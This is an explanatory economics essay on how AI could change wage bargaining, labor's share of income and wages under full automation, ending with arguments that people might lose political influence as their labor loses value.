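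## Replaceable workers, wage bargaining and labor's share of income

A company that would struggle to replace an employee usually has to pay that employee more. Labor economists often describe this with a formula based on John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining:

wage = b + β(y − b − f)

The worker produces y and has an outside option worth b, while the employer would earn f without this worker. The surplus, y − b − f, is what they gain by working together, and β is the worker's share of it. If the surplus is negative, they make no deal.

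Suppose a company employs a veteran and a novice, and splits the surplus equally with each of them, so β is 0.5.

| | Output (y) | Worker's outside option (b) | What the employer earns without this worker (f) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran before AI | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Novice before AI | 60 | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Veteran with AI | 120 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Novice with AI | 110 | 45 | 60 | 47.5 |

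AI raises the novice's output more than the veteran's, as in the leveling experiments, and the pay gap shrinks from 15 to 5. But the veteran's pay falls, and the novice earns about 6 percent more for producing 83 percent more. Ignoring other costs, including the price of the AI, labor's share of output falls from about 66 percent (105 out of 160) to about 43 percent (100 out of 230).

The main reason is that both workers have become easier to replace. Before AI, the best replacement for the veteran was another veteran, who would also produce 100 and earn 60. Finding and training that person would cost 20, leaving the company with 20. With AI, the company can replace either worker with a novice who produces 110, earns 47.5 and costs 2.5 to find and train, leaving the company with 60.

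This has an odd consequence. If a worker's replacement would produce and earn the same, and the two sides split the surplus equally, output cancels out of the formula:

wage = b + cost of replacing the worker

The novice earned 45 (40 + 5) before AI and earns 47.5 (45 + 2.5) with it. Software that doubled every novice's output would therefore raise novices' pay only if it also improved their outside options or made them harder to replace.

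### The same pay gap with a different labor share

The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the two outside options and for the workers' share of the surplus, even if output with AI stays at 120 and 110.

| With AI, if | Veteran's wage | Novice's wage | Pay gap | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers become easy to replace | 52.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 43% |
| Both are as hard to replace as before (f stays at 20 and 10) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 63% |
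| Both are easy to replace but get 75 percent of the surplus | 56.25 | 48.75 | 7.5 | 46% |
| Other employers offer each of them 90 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 5 | 83% |

If the workers were as hard to replace as before, AI would close the pay gap completely and barely change the labor share. Almost all of the fall to 43 percent comes from the employer's better alternatives. Tougher negotiating doesn't help much once those alternatives are good, because little surplus is left to negotiate over.

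Competition among employers helps workers much more. If rivals with the same software offer each worker 90, the company has to beat those offers. Replacements would also cost more, so f falls to 15. The pay gap is 5, as in the first row, but labor gets 83 percent of output instead of 43.

A union can also lower f, because an employer who could easily replace one worker may not be able to replace everyone at once. If a strike by both workers left the company with 30 instead of 120, they could bargain for a total of 145 instead of 100. But if the company can earn that 120 using AI without them, a strike wouldn't reduce it.

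Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, gave Quartz the example of a junior lawyer to illustrate a similar mechanism. The lawyer used to be able to demand 20 percent of what the firm billed for their work. Now the lawyer bills more but accepts 10 percent, because the firm could use AI instead. At those rates, the lawyer would have to bill twice as much to earn the same. Keum's percentages are illustrative and don't come from a survey. The closest data so far are from Upwork, where demand fell most for the freelancers with the best records.

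### When automation removes a wage premium

Some jobs pay more than the people in them could earn elsewhere, for example because a union negotiated the pay or because the employer wants to discourage people from leaving. This extra pay is an economic rent. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employers have the most to gain from automating these jobs, so automation tends to destroy rents.

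Suppose two workers could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Their company pays one $20 and the other $30, and a machine could do either job for $25 an hour. The company replaces only the $30 worker and saves $5 an hour. That worker takes a job at $20 and loses $10 an hour. The pay gap between the two workers has disappeared, but the workers and the company together are $5 an hour worse off, because the company now spends $25 on a machine to replace someone whose time is worth $20 elsewhere.

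So automation can be profitable even when it wastes resources, and it can make pay more equal by removing the better jobs.

Generative AI might destroy more rents, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere, than earlier computers did, since high-wage jobs are more exposed to it. But high pay isn't always a rent. A surgeon who could earn the same salary at any hospital receives no rent, though AI that could do surgery would lower what every hospital was willing to pay.

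### A record low that mostly predates AI

American workers received 52.8 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At the time, that was the lowest share in a series that starts in 1947. The bureau has since revised the data back to 2021, and the revised cost and price indexes imply a second-quarter share of about 53.4 percent. In November, the bureau put the third-quarter share at 53.0 percent and described it as the lowest on record.

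Most of the long decline in labor's share of U.S. income happened before ChatGPT. The share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to an older release cited in Crosby (2026, *A new low for American workers*), so even allowing for revisions, much of the drop came in the 2000s.

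The latest figures don't look like the result of an AI productivity boom either. By simple arithmetic,

growth in the labor share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in the prices of what businesses produce

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew by 4.5 percent, output per hour by 2.1 percent and output prices by 4.1 percent. Labor's share of income therefore fell by about 1.7 percent, or roughly 0.9 percentage points. An AI boom should show up as unusually fast growth in output per hour, but 2.1 percent is slightly below the average since 1947. Labor's share fell mainly because prices rose so quickly.

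Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also thinks that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate AI. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer companies. In the 1990s, too, a few technology companies captured the early gains, but cheap software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that this will happen again and thinks labor's share could fall below 50 percent.

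### Why published labor shares differ

By another measure, workers' share of income has already fallen below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department data on workers' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. On this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Because the measures differ, a headline such as Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) doesn't mean that workers' share suddenly dropped from 53 percent.

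The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of American output. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. The Commerce Department's broader measure of income covers all of these, including the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves.

Measures of labor's share also differ in how they treat the self-employed. A self-employed plumber might work 2,000 hours and earn $100,000 a year. Part of this is pay for work and part is a return on the van, the tools and the firm's reputation, but nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If those employees earn $35 an hour, the Bureau counts $70,000 as labor income and $30,000 as capital income. A measure that includes only employees' pay and benefits counts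 none of the $100,000 as labor income.

Both measures count a chief executive's salary as labor income and leave out the dividends that workers earn on their pension savings, so neither shows how ordinary workers are doing. Changes over time within one series are more informative than the difference between two series.

### Trade, unions and a few large firms

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, list several of economists' explanations for the long decline: technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Three of these fit clearly into the bargaining formula. Automation and the option of moving production abroad both raise f, while weaker unions reduce β and make workers easier to replace one at a time.

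Changes in market structure can lower labor's share of income in two ways. If fewer companies compete to hire people, workers have fewer good alternatives to their current jobs and so less bargaining power. But the labor share can also fall without any worker losing bargaining power. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from companies that pay 70 percent of their income to workers, and half from companies that pay 40 percent. The overall labor share is 55 percent. If customers switch to the lower-paying group until it produces 70 percent of output, the labor share falls to 49 percent, even though no company has changed how it divides its income.

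These causes are hard to separate, because an employer who can credibly threaten to automate a factory or move it abroad also faces a weaker union. Their importance may also change over time. McGeever, in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, thinks globalization is weakening, but not enough to reverse the decline in labor's share, and sees little sign of a union revival.

The cause matters because pay can rise even as the labor share falls. The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent while output per hour rises by 10 percent, the average wage rises by 4.5 percent. Autor and Kausik argue that automation that lowered the labor share would raise average wages in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between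 1954 and 2019.

That estimate has a technical weakness. In the simplest version of their model, a lower labor share raises wages if

labor share × ln(capital per hour worked) > 1

With a labor share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour worked, the left side is about 3.2, so automation raises wages. But if we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and the conclusion reverses. The size and even the direction of the estimated effect therefore depend on the units.

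A smaller share of a larger output can mean higher pay whether or not this estimate is right, but whether it does depends on why the share fell. Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy and acknowledge that wages should fall if companies instead use market power to take a larger share. They also expect a lower labor share to increase inequality of income and wealth even when it raises wages, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

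### Is employer power the real problem?

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute think American workers have done badly for decades because public policy weakened unions, let the minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment. In their view, people debating AI and jobs mostly blame the wrong thing. According to institute figures cited by McGeever, productivity rose more than 90 percent between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose only 33 percent.

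Bivens and Zipperer argue that economists who blame technology usually assume employers have no power over pay, then infer technology's effect from changes in pay, as in Katz and Murphy's equation. In practice, changing jobs is hard because people have to apply, rearrange child care, leave colleagues they like and perhaps switch health insurance. Employers can therefore pay somewhat less without losing everyone, so the same number of jobs is compatible with a range of wages. Laws and unions can then affect pay a lot without any change in technology.

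They also point out that the record doesn't fit a simple story about disruptive technology. The share of American employment that shifted between occupations was about 13 percent in the 1970s but only about 6 percent in the 2000s, after computers and the internet had spread. In the late 1990s, productivity grew quickly, but low unemployment gave most workers real raises. The pay advantage of college graduates has hardly changed since 2010, though that is a gap between workers, so it doesn't explain why workers as a group lost income to owners.

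In one of their examples, the same device can help either side. Trucking companies installed electronic recorders to check that drivers took the rest that safety rules require, and now also use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving freight. The same records could prove that a driver spent hours waiting unpaid at a port, but drivers rarely get paid for that time because they lack bargaining power.

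Bivens and Zipperer therefore want stronger unions, better social insurance and lower unemployment, rather than many labor policies specific to AI. Whether this would work depends on whether the employer would replace a worker with another person or with software. In the earlier example, better unemployment benefits might raise every worker's outside option from 45 to 55. If the replacements are other people, they will demand more too, so the veteran and the novice each get a raise of 10. If the replacement is software that earns the company 60 on its own, the novice's surplus becomes 110 − 55 − 60, or −5, and the company lets the novice go.

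Bivens and Zipperer make a good case about the past, when most technology still needed workers, but a weaker one about AI that can do a whole job. They regard technology as largely neutral and employer power as the root problem, but in the example AI itself creates employer power by improving the employer's alternatives. They wrote in 2024, when such systems were much less capable, and they accept that AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers.

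### Who owns the AI

Leigh is more worried that owners of capital will gain most even if pay gaps narrow, and cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. This mostly benefits households that already own a lot, and the higher returns compound over time.

Higher investment returns could widen the income gap between households even as AI narrows their pay gap. In a made-up example, one household earns $40,000 a year from work and has $50,000 in investments, while another earns $80,000 and has $2 million. With a 4 percent return on investments, their total incomes are $42,000 and $160,000. If AI changes their pay to $48,000 and $76,000 and raises the return to 6 percent, the pay gap falls from $40,000 to $28,000, but the gap in total income rises from $118,000 to $145,000.

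Leigh also points out that factories bought their own electric motors and offices bought their own computers, but many businesses now rent AI from a handful of companies. If every bank and law firm depends on the same few models, the companies that own those models could charge the rest of the economy something like a toll.

In the bargaining example, the employer would pay this toll. If the AI cost 40 per worker, the employer would have to pay it for a replacement too, so y and f would both fall by 40 and wages would stay the same. The toll would affect only which owners get the money. It could still hurt workers if it made the employer raise prices and lose customers, or if it discouraged new employers from entering the market.

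The owners may also live in a different country from the workers. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise could undercut countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines. For example, if an AI system handled customer chats without human help, much of the income that support agents in the Philippines earn could go to shareholders abroad.

Leigh is describing what could happen, not an effect of AI that economists have already measured.

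### Bargaining over AI so far

Some unions have already negotiated over AI. Bivens and Zipperer describe the Writers Guild of America's contract with the Hollywood studios, which lets writers use AI as a tool but bars studios from using it to deny them credit for their work. They also mention an agreement between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Microsoft promised to stay neutral when unions try to organize workers, and to discuss how AI could improve productivity, pay and working conditions.

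Other contracts limit the use of software to manage people. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* reports on a survey of union members' experiences with such terms. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that minimum standards and collective bargaining encourage employers to use AI alongside workers' skills instead of replacing them, citing Deutsche Telekom as a case study. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more power to counter employers who deploy AI.

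This is thin evidence about pay. It shows that workers who already have a union can win rules about AI, but not whether employers have used the threat of AI to offer lower wages. Unions that win good terms may also represent workers whom AI can't yet replace, so other workers might not get the same terms by unionizing.

A better test would compare wage offers for similar jobs before and after AI became able to do them, at employers that could use it and employers that couldn't. It would also have to measure more than base pay. Aaron Terrazas, a former chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Quartz that companies can quietly reduce compensation by trimming benefits, cutting bonuses or adding responsibilities without a raise. Payroll data wouldn't show the change for an experienced worker who kept the same salary but now had to check the AI's work for three other people.

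## What happens to wages if machines can do every task

An employer's threat to replace people with AI is most convincing when the AI can do the whole job. In some of the experiments where AI narrowed skill gaps, it nearly could, because people could hand in the AI's draft whenever it was better than their own. If the AI keeps improving and the people don't, it can go from closing the gap between workers to making all of them unnecessary.

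For example, three workers score 40, 60 and 80 on a task, and the better of the worker's and the machine's attempts counts.

| Machine's score | Final results | Gap between best and worst | What each worker adds to the machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 40, 60, 80 | 40 | – |
| 50 | 50, 60, 80 | 30 | 0, 10, 30 |
| 70 | 70, 70, 80 | 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 90 | 90, 90, 90 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

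In the last row, the weakest worker's score has risen from 40 to 90, but the employer would get the same 90 from any other worker or from the machine alone. When the machine scores 70, the workers' results are already nearly equal, but only the best worker adds anything to what the machine can do alone and so has something to bargain with. The performance gap can therefore shrink while the pay gap grows.

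Complete leveling doesn't always make skill worthless. If three workers who score 40, 60 and 80 alone could each add a tenth of their score to a machine draft that scores 90, the results would score 94, 96 and 98, and the employer would still want the best worker. People can also keep their jobs if machine time is scarce. A machine hour might be worth $90 on this task but $500 on drug research. A company with few machine hours would use them for drug research and hire all three workers for this task, even though the machine is better than any of them.

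### Is there a limit to how complex work can get?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises as technology improves.

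The economy needs all the tasks, so a lot of one is not much use without the others. When machines take over more of them, the economy produces more, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. But the same number of workers now crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. In the model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker, and people earn more than machines only while

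capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do / share they can't do

Korinek and Suh plot an economy with ten units of capital per worker. Their formulas give these values, with output and wages measured relative to an economy without automation:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
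| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 83 percent of tasks, then fall by 85 percent as machines take over the next 8 percent. Workers in this economy could get raises for decades and have no warning that their pay would fall.

The table holds capital fixed. In practice, people would invest in more machines, which would make the remaining human work more valuable again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and its outcome depends on how complex tasks are. If complexity has no limit and enough tasks are very complex, wages can rise forever. If too few are, wages eventually collapse despite the investment. If complexity has a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, however much people invest. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many harder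 tasks for people. Wages in that simulation collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

The argument for an upper limit is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. The main argument against it is that technology keeps creating new kinds of work. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the answer and considers whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI. This reply is strong because the history of new jobs is reassuring only if each new job continues to include something machines can't do, as new jobs always have until now.

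Even if machines could do everything, people might reserve some work for themselves. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labor scarce and wages growing. But there aren't many priests and judges, so to support wages across the economy, people would have to insist on human work in many ordinary jobs, even when a machine was cheaper and better. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but it would mean giving up more and more output.

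In another version of the model, workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of superstars then earns more and more while most workers' skills lose much of their value.

### Why high wages attract automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever people earn. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits the economist Phil Trammell with the objection that companies have a strong incentive to automate any human work that still pays well. In the table, an AI developer would gain most from automating the remaining human tasks just when wages peaked. Labor's share of income could therefore fall even if tasks could become complex without limit.

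A large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to automate a task, and companies can't simply automate work that the law reserves for people. But the objection still weakens the optimistic scenario, which depends on the best-paid human tasks staying unautomated for long enough, even though companies have a strong reason to automate them first.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

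Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies what happens to wages in the long run after machines become able to do everything. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because computing still costs something. If replacing a worker for an hour would take 100 units of computing, employing that worker frees those 100 units for other uses. Competition between employers then pushes the worker's pay up to what those units are worth:

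wage = A × C

Here A is how much output one unit of computing produces, and C is how much computing it would take to replace the worker. Total output is

A × (all computing + the computing needed to replace all workers)

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, replacing each worker would take 100 units of computing, and each unit produces $0.30 of output an hour.

| Units of computing | Hourly wage | Output per hour | Labor share |
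|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $30 | $60,000 | 50% |
| 900,000 | $30 | $300,000 | 10% |
| 9,900,000 | $30 | $3,000,000 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls, but the labor share tends toward zero because the amount of computing keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. In this model, the labor share is also the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working, which is half in the first row and 1 percent in the last. The paper's title refers to this result. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but after AGI "we would not be missed."

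Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, and that they might eventually reach 10^54. By these estimates, today's computers match at most about 100,000 brains, but the computing power of all human brains combined would be negligible compared with the eventual total. The estimates are rough, and AI can do many jobs without copying a brain, so they are a weak guide to how soon AI could replace most workers.

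Under the formula, workers who would take more computing to replace earn more. Years of training wouldn't matter in themselves, so someone whose work is easy for people but hard for machines could earn more than a highly trained expert. If a discovery cut the computing needed for every kind of work to a tenth, wages wouldn't change, because each unit of computing would also produce ten times as much. If it cut the computing needed for legal work alone, lawyers' pay would fall.

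### Work that is not worth automating

Machines may never take over some work, even if they can do it. Restrepo calls work such as producing energy or doing science "bottleneck" work, because it has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Work that doesn't have to expand, such as hospitality or live performance, is "supplementary". Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

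Fortune (2026) reports this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated. Even then, companies would leave this work to people only while people cost less than the computing that could replace them, so it might provide steady jobs but not steadily rising pay.

Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. The argument is that some of them could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn what they used to earn. If a competitive economy uses their labor differently, that labor must be worth at least as much in its new use.

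This argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also limited, people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, which would limit the damage. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals could hold back growth and worsen the outlook for wages.

Restrepo's result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model could both be true, because they measure wages from different starting points. The economy "before AGI" in Restrepo's proof has no computing at all, unlike today's. In Korinek and Suh's table, wages also end up no lower than they were before any automation, but they fall by 85 percent from their peak, so people used to the peak would be much worse off. Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose even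 if workers as a whole gained.

Pay gaps could widen sharply before AGI arrives. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each kind of work gradually. But if it is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, a discovery can suddenly cut pay across a whole occupation, while workers whose tasks machines can't yet do temporarily earn large premiums.

### When labor is no longer scarce

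Autor and Thompson consider two futures, one of which is bleaker than Restrepo's. In that future, AI can do everything better, faster and more cheaply than people, so human labor loses "all scarcity value". Beachfront property and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Workers in industrialized countries now receive about 60 percent of the value their economies produce.

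The two accounts differ mainly in how scarce they expect computing to be. In Restrepo's model, computing always has other valuable uses, so a person whose work saves some of it can earn a wage. If the computing needed to replace someone cost almost nothing, that wage could be too low to live on.

Autor and Thompson don't claim that this future is more likely than their other scenario, in which AI creates demand for kinds of expertise that we can't yet imagine, as earlier technologies did. But they warn that partnerships between people and machines can be brief. In chess and Go, a person and a computer together could beat either one alone, but computers soon improved so much that the person no longer helped.

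### Can machines match expert judgment?

Two results from October 2026 make it harder to assume, as people often do, that humans will keep an advantage in judgment after AI has taken over more routine work.

The first comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who worked alone with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. Choosing the next question or test takes judgment because it depends on what the doctor already suspects.

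However, the physicians were generalists, and hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Sizov, 2026). The report attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with Microsoft's panel adding further gains. If so, general progress in AI could keep raising the score without any improvement to the medical part of the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

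The second result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested whether AI can choose good scientific experiments. AI models and 24 human experts worked on research tasks such as training a language model or selecting data for one. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone, to separate judgment from programming skill.

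The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task, though with only eight tasks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including pay and computing. By Restrepo's reasoning, if AI could do an expert's whole job this cheaply, the expert's pay would have to fall a long way for employers to keep hiring people. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025.

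But Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone a problem to solve and a clear score to aim for, and real researchers often have neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no completely new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, but the experts' solutions had none either, so this result doesn't show a remaining human advantage.

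Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether AI can decide which research is worth doing. Anthropic has built a test that comes closer, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers' preferences between them. But such a test could hardly show that AI had overtaken the experts. Human researchers agree with the preferred answers only an estimated 77 percent of the time, and a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them.

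The diagnosis study and TasteVal both compare AI with people working without it. The experts in TasteVal, for example, couldn't use AI to design their experiments. In the three-worker example, these studies help show whether the machine now scores higher than the best worker, but not whether that worker can still improve the machine's draft, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to keep an expert.

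### No date, and different assumptions about ownership

None of these models predicts when machines will be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 5 and 20 years, numbers they took from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Restrepo describes the long run and gives no dates. Autor and Thompson, relying on their judgment rather than their theory, are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

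The effect of a wage collapse on people's incomes depends on who owns the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. In their table, as machines go from doing 83 to 91 percent of tasks, this household's income rises from 8.6 to 11, even though its wage falls from 6.7 to 1. A family that owned no capital would have only the wage, so its income would fall by 85 percent.

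Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing, and suggests either redistributing it through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land. Autor and Thompson think a tiny group could end up owning most of what produces income. They propose "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a share of productive assets from birth. They prefer this to a universal basic income, which would last only as long as it had political support.

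## Does losing economic usefulness mean losing political power?

Universal basic capital and other plans to replace wages depend on governments that still answer to people who no longer work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would. They argue that people could lose control of their own societies even if no AI system ever seized power and AI never made a sudden leap. Their argument has six steps:

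1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward behavior that harms people, such as making products addictive. AI could be better than people at earning those rewards.
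5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may be unable to recover their influence.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human analysts may fear falling behind a rival.

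Several kinds of leverage depend on work. A strike hurts an employer only if production stops. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money to spend, which most people get from wages. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. Even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI could run the factories, generate the tax revenue and replace the soldiers and police, people would lose all this leverage at about the same time.

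Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

The paper describes these mechanisms but doesn't test them. Its most disputable claim is that institutions treat people well largely because they need people's labor. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this is hard to see, since no society has ever functioned without human labor. The closest available evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue and from periods when workers became scarce.

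### Rich without influence, or poor in a rich economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose people direct $70 of the $100 that an economy spends each year, and AI systems direct the other $30. After decades of growth, people direct $140 and AI systems direct $860. If prices haven't changed, people can buy twice as much as before, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 14 percent. If AI companies also bid up land and energy until the things people need cost three times as much, $140 buys only what about $47 used to. People are then worse off in absolute terms, although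 economic growth would look excellent in both cases.

People can also depend on AI without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and change the rules, and have no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets software run its water supply still has control if it can replace the software. By this standard, a country might not be disempowered even if most of its people had lost their jobs.

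### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives, which they call the "intelligence curse". In their view, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that depends on taxing engineers will build schools to train more of them, while one funded by oil has less reason to. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people, as oil does.

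They think AI could be worse than oil in two ways. Oil eventually runs out, which gives even an autocrat a reason to train people for other work. Oil states also need human officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace.

A common objection is that people will always want some human workers, such as teachers. Drago and Laine respond that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but somebody still has to pay for the school, and a government that cares only about revenue has no reason to do so if the pupils will never earn taxable wages.

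The effect on taxes can be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of the economy's output:

s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent when that share is 10 percent.

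The government could tax something else. Irwin and colleagues favor a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, collected where people use the AI rather than where its owner is based. This would let countries without their own AI companies raise money too. The tax might keep the government solvent, but it wouldn't make the government depend on workers for money again.

### What oil does to governments

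In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested several reasons. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people have less cause to demand a say. These rulers can also pay for more police and soldiers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, so Haber and Menaldo followed the same countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil money until governments took control of it in the 1970s, and found that oil did hinder democracy after that. If Andersen and Ross are right, the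 harm depends on who gets the money, which matters for AI too.

It is also hard to tell whether dependence on oil causes bad government or results from it. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 per person from oil, but one earns $9,000 per person from everything else and the other only $1,000. Oil provides 10 percent of income in the richer country and 50 percent in the poorer one. If bad government ruined the poorer country's other industries, a researcher might see its dependence on oil and wrongly blame oil for the bad government. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte raised this problem in 2008 and found that abundant natural resources were not bad for growth.

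Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil in 1969, and its national oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not.

This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI becomes a major source of income. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but the country still depends on its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes. Its example therefore doesn't show that a democracy could survive after most people's work had lost its value.

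Autocracies with oil also differ a great deal. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion until the mid-1970s.

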